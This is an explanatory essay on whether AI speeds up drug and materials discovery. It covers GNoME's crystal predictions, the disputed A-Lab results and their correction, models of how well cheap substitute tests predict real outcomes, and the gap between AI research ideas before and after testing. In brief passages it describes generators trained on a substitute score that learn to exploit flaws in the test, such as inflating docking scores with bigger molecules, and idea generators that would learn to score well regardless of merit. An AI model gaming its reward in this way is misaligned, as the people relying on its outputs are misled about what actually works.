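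Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that trials could take about a year once AI designs better drugs. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply published by Asimov Press, argues that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting a thousand patients takes as long for a good drug as for a bad one, and side effects take time to appear.

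Amodei is partly right, because a better drug can be tested in a smaller trial. By the same square-root rule as before, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. But that reduces only the number of patients. If the trial measures how much lung capacity people lose in a year, as it does for rentosertib, each patient still has to take the drug for a year.

Testing also informs discovery. Asimov Press' *Clinic-in-the-Loop* argues that even failed trials reveal how a drug went wrong, which improves the next design. AI models of disease need data from people, and trials are one of the main ways to get it. More and faster trials could therefore raise the success rate of later candidates. If so, funding discovery at the expense of testing would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about discovery.

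## Making and measuring predicted materials

Testing a material is much cheaper than testing a drug because most new materials never go through trials in patients. But there are far more candidate materials, including millions of crystals that software has predicted and nobody has made.

Whether a predicted crystal works depends on at least four questions: whether anyone can make it, whether it is new, whether it has a useful property, and whether a factory could produce it at a sensible price. Each question needs its own test with its own cost, and a crystal can easily pass one test and fail the next. The usual computer prediction addresses only part of the first question.

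### What a stability calculation leaves out

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. Researchers estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method from quantum mechanics. They then compare it with the energy of everything else the same atoms could form. If some mixture of other compounds has less energy, the crystal could release energy by turning into that mixture, so it doesn't count as stable.

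Here is a made-up example, with energies in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The pure elements A and B have an energy of zero, and the only known compound, AB, has −100. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of A, which averages −50. If A₃B has a calculated energy of −60, it is 10 lower than that mixture and counts as stable. Then someone discovers A₂B, at −90. The four atoms could now form one unit of A₂B and one atom of A, which averages −67.5, so A₃B no longer counts as stable, even though its own calculated energy is still −60.

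The *convex hull* is the set of lowest energies that known compounds, or mixtures of them, can reach at each composition. A crystal on the hull counts as stable, and one slightly above it might still form.

Whether a compound is predicted to be stable therefore depends on which competing compounds are in the database and how accurate the energies are. Predictions from the large databases often conflict. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) included 31 proposed compounds that appeared in more than one database, and 14 of them were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

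The standard calculation is also for absolute zero, while the furnaces that make these compounds often run at around 1,000 °C. Heat favours disorder, in which two elements share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large catalogue of known crystals, have some disorder, but the structures in the prediction databases are all perfectly ordered. The calculation doesn't show how to make a compound either, and one that is predicted to be stable can still form too slowly to be practical.

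### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

The best-known predictions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals, for example by swapping elements. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, DFT calculations checked the promising ones, and the team retrained the network on the results. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network predicted to be stable passed the DFT check, up from less than 6% at the start. This saves a lot of computing time, but both the prediction and the check are calculations rather than experiments.

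GNoME produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many of them competed with each other, as A₃B and A₂B do in the example, and only 381,000 were on the hull once the team included them all. The new structures also pushed at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable off the hull, and Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that later discoveries could do the same to theirs.

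Other researchers had independently made 736 of the 381,000 structures, or about 0.2%. This shows that the method can predict real crystals, but 0.2% isn't its success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. We also don't know how many of those someone had tried and failed to make, since catalogues of crystals leave out failed attempts.

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined the claims and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked at a small fraction of the database and found predictions that seemed to be perfectly ordered versions of known crystals that are in reality disordered.

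The GNoME team offers lists of potentially useful materials for other people to search, including about 52,000 layered materials that might suit electronics and 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries. These uses are also predictions. In a later presentation, team member Aykol (2024) gave a more concrete example, in which chemists had used GNoME's calculated energies to guide the synthesis of new chlorides. This is a sensible use of the energies and partly answers the critics, but it doesn't show whether the chlorides themselves are useful.

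### The A-Lab's 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the GNoME paper. It describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots run experiments to make crystals like those GNoME predicts, with little human help.

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. Each target had to be on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. The team removed compounds that turned up in automatic searches of earlier work, and any that contained rare or toxic elements or would react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

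For each target, software trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program proposed new recipes based on the reactions the lab had observed so far.

In 17 days the lab tried 355 recipes, and the team reported making 41 of the 58 targets. Only 37% of the recipes worked, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a compound is impossible to make. Of the 17 targets the lab did not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. A few others probably failed because the calculations were wrong. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly predicts to be very unstable.

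Szymanski and colleagues give times but no price per sample. A furnace held up to eight samples, warmed them slowly to 300 °C and then faster to their final temperature, and kept them there for four hours. For a final temperature of 1,000 °C, that comes to about seven hours before cooling. The X-ray scan took eight minutes. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* put the lab's pace in 2026 at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, but this measures only the speed of its experiments, not how many of the results are correct.

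### How software read the X-ray patterns

X-rays scatter off the atoms in a crystal and emerge strongly only at certain angles. A plot of their intensity against angle has a series of peaks that can help identify the crystal. If the sample is a mixture, the peaks of its components overlap, and someone has to work out which crystals it contains and how much of each.

The A-Lab used a neural network to make an initial identification of the crystals in each sample. For each target, the team trained the network on simulated patterns of known crystals containing the same elements, with random variations to imitate impurities and other flaws. The team also had to simulate the target's pattern, because nobody had measured it. To analyze a sample, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer.

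A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, a standard technique that adjusts the details of the proposed crystals, such as the distances between atoms, until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. When the fit was still poor, people took over. If they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted crystal with a disordered version and counted a match with that version as a success. Szymanski and colleagues mention this practice in their methods section, and it became a large part of the dispute that followed.

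### The reanalysis and the correction

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the paper online soon after it came out. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in the full reanalysis by Leeman and colleagues. It covers 43 products, which are the 41 that the lab reported and two more that it made with human help. In 36 of them, the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. The reanalysis found at least one of four errors in 35 of those 36:

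| Error | Number of products |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, where a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| A very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| A different structure substituted for the predicted one | 8 |
| A correct identification of a compound already in the catalogue | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

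Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, shows how the argument works. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel each have their own positions. This order would produce an additional peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can also mix at random in any proportion, and the mixture's repeat distance ranges from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample's repeat distance was 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way between the two, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists have studied these mixtures for years. Five of the other products were probably known relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

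The more general criticism is that the A-Lab tested whether its target could explain a pattern but didn't properly test whether known compounds could explain it just as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist should try the known compounds first and claim a new one only if those don't explain the pattern. Their own evidence is imperfect because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. Finding no evidence of order also doesn't show that a sample is disordered.

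Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data to support the results and agreed that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that his new evidence supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. This evidence doesn't answer the main objection, because an ordered crystal and a random mixture can contain the same elements in the same proportions.

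In the formal correction, published in 2026 as *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, then manually checked the other 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 out of 57 targets. Reviewers checked the new analysis, and the original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

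The counts in the correction and the reanalysis partly measure different things. As Di Gianluca and colleagues point out, the 36 include partly disordered versions of the targets. The A-Lab could have made some version of all 36 without making anything new to science. But the correction and the reanalysis also differ on the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues considered 18 of the fits too poor to rely on, while the correction leaves only four compounds in doubt.

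### What a false positive costs

The formula for the cost per confirmed success assumed that a test never passes a candidate that doesn't work, which would have been wrong for the A-Lab. The lab used 355 recipes, or 8.7 per compound if it made 41 compounds and 9.9 if it made 36. If the goal was a compound new to science, none of the 355 recipes succeeded by the critics' count.

The robots and furnaces seem to have worked properly. Most of the trouble came from the software that interpreted the measurements and from the definition of success, both of which cost little compared with building and running a robotic laboratory. The price of a test is not a sign of its accuracy, because an inexpensive part can make the whole test unreliable.

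Some of the errors were also quick to find. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search that took a few seconds to find close matches among known crystals for all 43 products. A close match isn't necessarily the same compound, but a chemist can use it to decide which known compounds to check. Later work at the A-Lab, reported in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), began by comparing each sample's pattern with two catalogues of known structures. The researchers used *Dara* (2025), a program designed to consider several explanations of a pattern instead of only one.

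Some information isn't in the X-ray pattern, so better software can't recover it. X-rays scatter off electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons look almost the same. Iron and cobalt differ by one electron. In two compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made from aluminium, iron and cobalt, the peaks that would show whether the iron and cobalt were ordered would be at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest peak. Repeating an ordinary scan is unlikely to help, but a different kind of measurement might. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends independent second measurements for automated laboratories, which would add to the cost of every sample.

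Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable human would have to analyse the patterns until AI systems could handle mixed sites. Di Gianluca and colleagues still work roughly that way. They instructed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run refinements, and chose the final structure themselves.

### Predicting which compounds will form

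Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that were on or close to the hull in at least one of three large databases. They used arc melting, which fuses the elements with an electric arc. Melting took at most two and a half minutes per sample, but some samples then spent a week in a furnace at 1,000 °C.

Only eight of the 34 formed the predicted crystal or another ordered arrangement of the same composition, and three of those eight were already known. The team had tried to screen out known compounds at the start, mainly using the databases' own labels, but found the earlier reports only in a more thorough literature search. A novelty check can therefore also mistake known compounds for new ones. By their strictest standard, which requires the predicted ordered crystal and no earlier report of the compound, they made three new materials, or 9% of what they attempted.

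They compare this with several earlier attempts, including those by teams whose lead authors were Gautier, Narayan and Prein:

| Team | Compounds attempted | Compounds formed | Were they new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| Narayan | 15 | 0 | None formed |
| Prein | 16 | 7 | Six were already known |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | Disputed |
| Di Gianluca | 34 | 8 | Three were already known |

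The teams used different methods and definitions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, 0% to 94% is a wide range for compounds that calculations had rated as stable or nearly stable. The base rate seems to depend heavily on how a team chooses its candidates. Gautier's team chose compounds with a large margin of stability from a single, well-understood family. Its purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in the 2026 study.

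Di Gianluca and colleagues found three conditions that would have helped separate their successes from their failures. The compound had to be below the hull in one particular database, a model that uses only the chemical formula had to give it less than a 20% probability of disorder, and a simulation of the crystal's vibrations had to show that the atoms would stay in place. Eleven of the 34 compounds met all three conditions. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did.

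Applying these conditions beforehand would have reduced attempts per compound formed from 4.3 to 1.4, cutting the cost of synthesis by about two thirds without new DFT calculations. But the team worked out the combination after seeing the results, so it will probably do less well on a new list of candidates.

Disorder is also a problem for generative models, which generate new crystals instead of scoring variations on old ones. MatterGen, a Microsoft model published in 2025, generated TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, as an ordered crystal. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made a disordered form in 1971.

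### From a new compound to a useful one

After making a crystal, a laboratory has to measure each property separately to find out whether the crystal is useful. The A-Lab, for example, now measures how well ions move through some of its samples, as a test for batteries. Being new doesn't make a compound useful, and a compound from 1971 may have a valuable property that nobody has looked for. A laboratory that wants a better battery therefore has no particular reason to care whether a compound is new, unless it also claims a discovery.

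Production at scale depends on factors that a stability calculation leaves out, such as the price of the ingredients. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention that the supply of rare earth elements, including gadolinium, is concentrated in few places and exposed to political risk. One of the three new materials from the 2026 study contains gadolinium, and all three contain platinum. TiPt₅Si is about 93% platinum by weight, so it would need a very valuable property to be worth producing in bulk. The A-Lab's team avoided this problem by excluding platinum and other rare elements before choosing its targets, a check that requires only the chemical formula.

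## Cheap substitute tests and how well they predict the real result

The stability calculations behind GNoME's list of crystals are *substitute tests*, cheaper measurements or simulations used to predict the result of the decisive test. Any field with expensive decisive tests relies on them, because nobody can afford to synthesize every candidate material or try every candidate drug in patients.

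| Substitute test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The calculated energy of a crystal, or how well a molecule should fit a protein | Anything that isn't in the equations, such as disorder |
| Cell assay | The effect of a drug on living cells in a dish | The rest of the body, which absorbs, alters and removes the drug |
| Animal model | The effect on an animal with a version of the disease | Differences between the animal's disease and the patient's |
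| Biomarker | A measurement in patients, such as blood pressure | Effects of the drug that bypass the biomarker |
| Judgement | The score that an expert or an AI model gives a proposal | Whatever only the experiment would reveal |

Most drug candidates go through several substitute tests in turn, and developers usually judge each test by how well its results match those of the next. A cell assay is considered good if the drugs it picks also do well in mice. But *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) points out that two early tests can agree closely while neither predicts what happens in patients.

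Animal tests predict human results poorly in some diseases. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research translated into randomised human trials. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carry over to patients, despite massive investment. Judgement by AI models is cheaper still, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that it varies substantially in quality between tasks, so someone has to check it against human ratings for each new use.

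### Predictive validity as a correlation

*Predictive validity* is how closely a substitute test's results track those of the decisive test. Scannell and Bosley measure it as the correlation coefficient *r* between the two sets of results across the candidates. If *r* is 1, the substitute ranks the candidates in the same order as the decisive test, and if *r* is 0, it is no better than choosing at random.

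Suppose two candidates are chosen at random, and substitute scores and real results both follow a bell curve. The candidate with the higher substitute score also has the better real result 60% of the time when *r* is 0.3, 67% when it is 0.5, and 86% when it is 0.9.

Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same answer when someone repeats it. A bigger sample improves only reliability.

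### Scannell and Bosley's decision model

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain how drug research could become less productive while its tools improved so much. Their basic model has four parts:

1. Every candidate has a substitute score and a true score, which is its result on the decisive test. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. This means that each follows a bell curve and that the average true score rises in a straight line with the substitute score.
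2. A candidate works if its true score is above some threshold. The height of this threshold sets the base rate, for which they compare 1% with one in 100,000.
3. The developer takes a candidate forward if its substitute score is above a second threshold. A threshold of 2.32 standard deviations admits the top hundredth of candidates, and 3.09 admits the top thousandth.
4. The model then gives the share of the candidates taken forward that really work.

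The number of candidates a laboratory can screen also limits how strict the threshold in step 3 can be. A laboratory that accepts only one candidate in a thousand has to screen a thousand to get one.

Over much of the range examined in the paper, raising *r* by 0.1 increased the share of working candidates more than screening ten times as many did. In some cases, a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold change in throughput. According to the paper, most people in drug discovery would probably dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise but consider a tenfold increase in throughput a great success.

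The value of throughput also depends on *r*. Screening more candidates helps a lot when *r* is high and working candidates are very rare, but when *r* is very low, even several orders of magnitude more screening has almost no effect. It therefore makes sense to improve a test before automating it, and to automate it only if automation doesn't make it less valid.

Adding weak tests is an inefficient way to make up for the lack of a good one. In one comparison, with a single test that had a 0.9 correlation with the real result, it took 14 candidates to find each working one. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, it took 70, and a larger share of failures got through.

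These results depend on the assumptions. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions, and the results were often similar but sometimes different. They chose the numbers to suit the early stages of drug research, where at most a tenth of candidates would succeed, so the results don't carry over directly to late trials. The model also uses the same *r* for every candidate, including the rare, extremely high scorers that a large screen selects.

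### A hundred times more candidates or a slightly better test

A simpler version of the model shows why small gains in validity matter so much. Suppose that a laboratory scores *N* candidates and takes only the best one forward. Under the same assumptions,

true score = *r* × substitute score + error

where the error is independent of the substitute score. Choosing the highest substitute score therefore leaves the average error at zero, and the winner's expected true score is *r* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. That maximum grows very slowly. It is about 3.85 for 10,000 draws and 4.86 for a million.

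The last column of the table assumes a base rate of 2%, as in the earlier cost example.

| Candidates scored | *r* | Winner's expected true score | Chance that the winner works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 1.46 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 | 44% |

Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.4 helps slightly more than scoring a hundred times as many candidates. A laboratory with an *r* of 0.3 would have to score around eight billion candidates to match one that scores 10,000 with an *r* of 0.5.

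These percentages replace the base rate in the formula for the cost per confirmed success. If generating and scoring candidates is free and each decisive test costs $50,000, a laboratory that picks candidates at random spends $2.5 million per success. Testing only the top-scoring candidate from each batch of 10,000 reduces this to about $290,000 with an *r* of 0.3, and to about $110,000 with an *r* of 0.5.

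So even a poor substitute can save a lot of money, and much of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. The expected maximum of 20 draws is 1.87, almost half the expected maximum of 10,000. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery programmes, found that with a budget for making 200 molecules, scoring 20 molecules for every one tested raised the share of successful programmes from 7% to 73%. This fits the model, which predicts large gains from more candidates as long as the score is informative and the laboratory isn't already scoring thousands.

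### Why so few people know the validity of their tests

Measuring *r* requires putting the same candidates through both tests, including the expensive, decisive one. Suppose 30 drugs have been tested in both mice and patients, and the results have a correlation of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.66, so the mouse test could be anything from nearly useless to very good. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 would take about 270 drugs. The drugs that reach patients are also mostly ones that did well in mice, and the correlation within such a narrow group tends to be lower than among all candidates.

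For the diseases that most need new drugs, it is unfortunately hard to find out how well an animal model predicts results in humans. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* notes that where only a few weakly effective drugs exist, researchers can hardly use them to test the model's predictions.

Scannell and Bosley think a decline in the validity of disease models contributes to Eroom's law. A good model of a disease leads to good drugs, which leave less reason to work on that disease. Researchers move on to diseases with worse models, and keep using those models because they have no others. The average validity of the models in use would then fall over time, which could cancel out large gains in speed.

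They presented this as a hypothesis. Scannell and Singh (2025) are more definite in *The predictive validity crisis*, calling the "collapse of predictive validity" in preclinical models the core problem. That seems too confident given how hard predictive validity is to measure, although the theory does explain how results could get worse while tools got better.

Between those two papers, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues made the argument to a wider audience in the drug industry in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022). They noted that raising a correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 is surprisingly valuable, but that the improvement is rarely practical to measure. They also compared good drugs to small oases in big deserts, where heading in a slightly wrong direction is enough to miss them.

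In July 2026, Scannell discussed the idea with Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. He said that everyone in the industry already prefers good models to bad ones, but they don't expect that "marginally better models are much better than marginally worse models". He also warned that feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster. He said the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 but hasn't started to rise.

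Scannell blames incentives for much of the neglect. Scientists who admit that their disease model is poor risk losing their programme. A company that pays for a better model can lose its advantage once it publishes early trial data, because competitors can then copy the target without paying for the model. Academics gain little from spending years checking whether a mouse responds to drugs as people do.

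The industry's financial models are another obstacle. They usually give each phase a fixed chance of success that doesn't depend on the results of earlier phases, so a better early test has no effect on a drug's calculated value. In 2025, Scannell and John Mellnik proposed splitting that chance in two:

chance of passing = (share of good drugs × true positive rate) + (share of bad drugs × false positive rate)

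In this version, a more accurate early test changes the mix of good and bad drugs that reach the next phase, and an investor can calculate what that change is worth. Scannell has used the approach to value organ-on-a-chip tests for liver damage.

A company can also choose diseases that already have good tests. Drug Target Review gives Vertex and Regeneron as examples of companies that prioritise diseases with exceptionally strong evidence from human genetics.

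Another option is to use models that are wrong in different ways, which Scannell calls "uncorrelated wrongness". If twelve models each have an *r* of 0.3 and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has an *r* of about 0.74. If the models share many errors and correlate at 0.5 with each other, the average only reaches about 0.41. Scannell's company, Etheros, is based on compounds that did well in 12 studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different brain and nerve injuries. He has an interest in believing that these errors are independent, and trials in patients will have to settle whether they are.

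### Why the best scores are exaggerated

In the example with 10,000 candidates and an *r* of 0.3, the winner has an average substitute score of 3.85 and an average true score of 1.16. The difference of 2.69 is luck. A candidate can reach the top because it is good or because the substitute test overrates it, and both are usually true of the very top candidates. With a million candidates the difference grows to 3.40, so a larger screen produces a winner with a higher substitute score, but that score also overstates the true one by more.

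This happens even if the substitute test is unbiased for a typical candidate. In the basic model it is only a disappointment, because the winner's true score still rises with *N*. Real tests can do worse, since some candidates score high for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, a molecule might glow under the light that an assay uses to detect activity.

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has an average true score but produces a false signal of this kind, which beats every genuine score. With 1,000 candidates and an *r* of 0.3, there is probably no false signal, and the winner's expected true score is 0.88. With 10,000 candidates it falls to 0.43, because there is a 63% chance that the winner is a false signal. With a million there are about a hundred false signals and the expected true score is practically zero, so more screening has made the result worse. Laboratories therefore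 check their best candidates with a different kind of measurement, which costs much less than a trial but only catches the flaws that someone thought of.

Training a generator on the substitute score makes the problem worse. In an ordinary screen, flawed candidates turn up by accident. A generator is rewarded for raising the score, whether by improving the candidate or by exploiting a flaw in the test, so it will learn whichever is easier. Docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, often give larger molecules better scores because each extra atom adds another point of contact. A generator can therefore raise its score by making molecules bigger, even if they bind no better and are harder for the body to absorb.

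The measured *r* then becomes unreliable, because researchers measured it on ordinary candidates and the generator now produces unusual ones. *Step Forward Cross Validation for Bioactivity Prediction* describes a version of this problem in drug discovery. The models learn from compounds that chemists have already measured but are meant to predict the properties of compounds that nobody has made, and published studies often don't test them properly for that. There are more than 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules, so a generator can propose many that are unlike those already measured.

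### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and they are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. They could quickly check whether a drug did this by recording the heart's rhythm, but finding out whether it saved lives would take a large trial.

The extra beats were a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of an outcome that matters to patients. Regulators sometimes approve drugs based on such measurements. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared this surrogate with deaths. Its researchers first gave patients a drug and selected those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo.

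In a trial that Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had already passed the substitute test in those same patients.

Doctors had relied on the finding that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often. Predictive validity depends on a correlation across treatments, namely whether drugs that suppress more extra beats also prevent more deaths. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them wouldn't repair it. The drugs also slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, which can itself cause a fatal rhythm.

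This trial is famous because the surrogate failed so badly, so it isn't typical. Blood pressure has a much better record, since several unrelated types of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. Someone would need evidence from different types of drug to trust a surrogate for the next drug, and that evidence only exists after several decisive tests.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

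Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested a different substitute, expert judgement of research ideas. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for language model research without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and gave the AI ideas higher scores. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea (24 from the AI and 19 from people) and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

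Each project took an average of 103 hours. At the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each idea cost about $2,700 before computing and reviews, which explains why most researchers judge ideas without carrying them out.

These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the experiments:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
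| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference could be due to chance in an analysis that counts each idea once. The study therefore shows that the AI's apparent lead was exaggerated, but not that its ideas were worse.

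Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a successful version would be worth publishing. Afterwards, they could see the results, along with missing comparisons and high computing costs that few had noticed in the proposals. Six AI ideas had also impressed reviewers with plans for large studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Removing these six ideas from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

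Selection probably explains part of the drop. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the AI system produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The AI ideas were therefore chosen from a large pool for how good they looked, whereas each human idea came from an expert who wrote one proposal. Ideas selected this way should drop more when tested. But AI systems may also be good at writing attractive proposals, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

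The correlation between an idea's scores before and after was between −0.32 and 0.21, depending on the measure and on who wrote the idea. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few ideas. For the overall score of the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.32. That interval includes the *r* of 0.3 from the example, so expert judgement could still be as useful as the substitute test there. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a system based on a 2024 model, so the gap may differ in size in chemistry or with newer systems.

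Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how well an idea will work, and using the predictions to rank ideas or reward an idea generator. Ranking could save a lot of work even if the predictions correlate only modestly with real results. Rewarding the generator is riskier, because it would learn to produce ideas that score well whether or not they work.

### When accepted errors become training data

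When a substitute test wrongly passes a candidate, the error can affect later work if other researchers or AI systems build on that candidate. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop in which an AI system generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the system learns from everything accepted so far. The paper mentions GNoME as an example of a system with imperfect checks.

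Let *m* be the share of generated candidates that are both correct and new, and *u* the share that are wrong. The remainder are correct but already known. Let *s* be the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, as before, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then, among the new discoveries and errors that the system accepts in one round,

share that are errors = *f* × *u* / (*s* × *m* + *f* × *u*)

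Suppose the checker accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones, and half of all candidates are wrong. If the share of candidates that are new discoveries, *m*, is 10%, about 5% of the additions are errors. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, *m* falls. Errors make up a third of the additions when *m* is 1% and 83% when it is 0.1%, even though the checker's error rates have not changed. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

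The checker must be more accurate as discoveries become rarer. To keep errors below a tenth of the additions, the checker in this example could accept at most 2.2% of wrong candidates at the beginning, but only 0.022% when *m* has fallen to 0.1%.

Retraining can then amplify the errors. If the system generates more candidates like the ones it has accepted, a false discovery leads to more of the same kind. The paper shows that keeping the generator close to a fixed starting distribution limits this amplification, though doing so doesn't remove existing errors.

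The mathematics is simple, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The model assumes that candidates are drawn independently, that the checker's decisions are independent of each other, that each round rarely finds the same new thing twice, and that nobody goes back and removes errors. The trap occurs only if *m* falls faster than *f* × *u*, so a generator that learns to avoid wrong candidates, or finds a new area with many easy discoveries, could escape it. Avestimehr and colleagues call the framework stylised, acknowledge that it leaves out correlated errors and delays in checking, and don't measure contamination in a real system.

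Correlated errors could easily make things worse in materials science. If a calculation wrongly favours ordered crystals, the error will recur in every round, and a network trained on its results will learn it too.

In one of the paper's simple models, spending more on each check lowers the false positive rate. If the two are inversely proportional, keeping the same share of errors when *m* falls a hundredfold requires spending a hundred times as much on each check. Each new discovery also takes a hundred times as many candidates, so the cost per new discovery rises 10,000-fold when checking is the main expense.

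## Choosing which candidates to test on a limited budget

A laboratory can run an imperfect substitute test on every candidate and pay for the decisive test only on those that pass.

Suppose that 1% of candidates work, that generating them is free, and that an error-free decisive test costs $10,000. Testing every candidate then costs $1,000,000 per confirmed success. Suppose a laboratory instead screens 10,000 candidates first, using a filter that costs $10 per candidate and passes 80% of the working candidates and 5% of the failing ones. Of the 100 candidates that work, 80 pass, as do 495 of the 9,900 that don't. The laboratory spends $100,000 on the filter and $5.75 million on 575 decisive tests, or about $73,000 for each of the 80 working candidates it finds.

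Only about 14% of the candidates that pass the filter work, which sounds poor but is fourteen times the base rate. The savings shrink quickly if the filter lets through more of the failing candidates:

| Failing candidates that pass | Share of passed candidates that work | Cost per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | $24,000 |
| 5% | 14% | $73,000 |
| 20% | 4% | $259,000 |
| 50% | 1.6% | $630,000 |
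| 80% | 1% | $1,001,000 |

At 80%, the filter passes working and failing candidates equally often, so it amounts to picking at random for an extra $10 each. In general, a filter saves money as long as its price per candidate is below

cost of the decisive test × (share of working candidates that pass − share of all candidates that pass)

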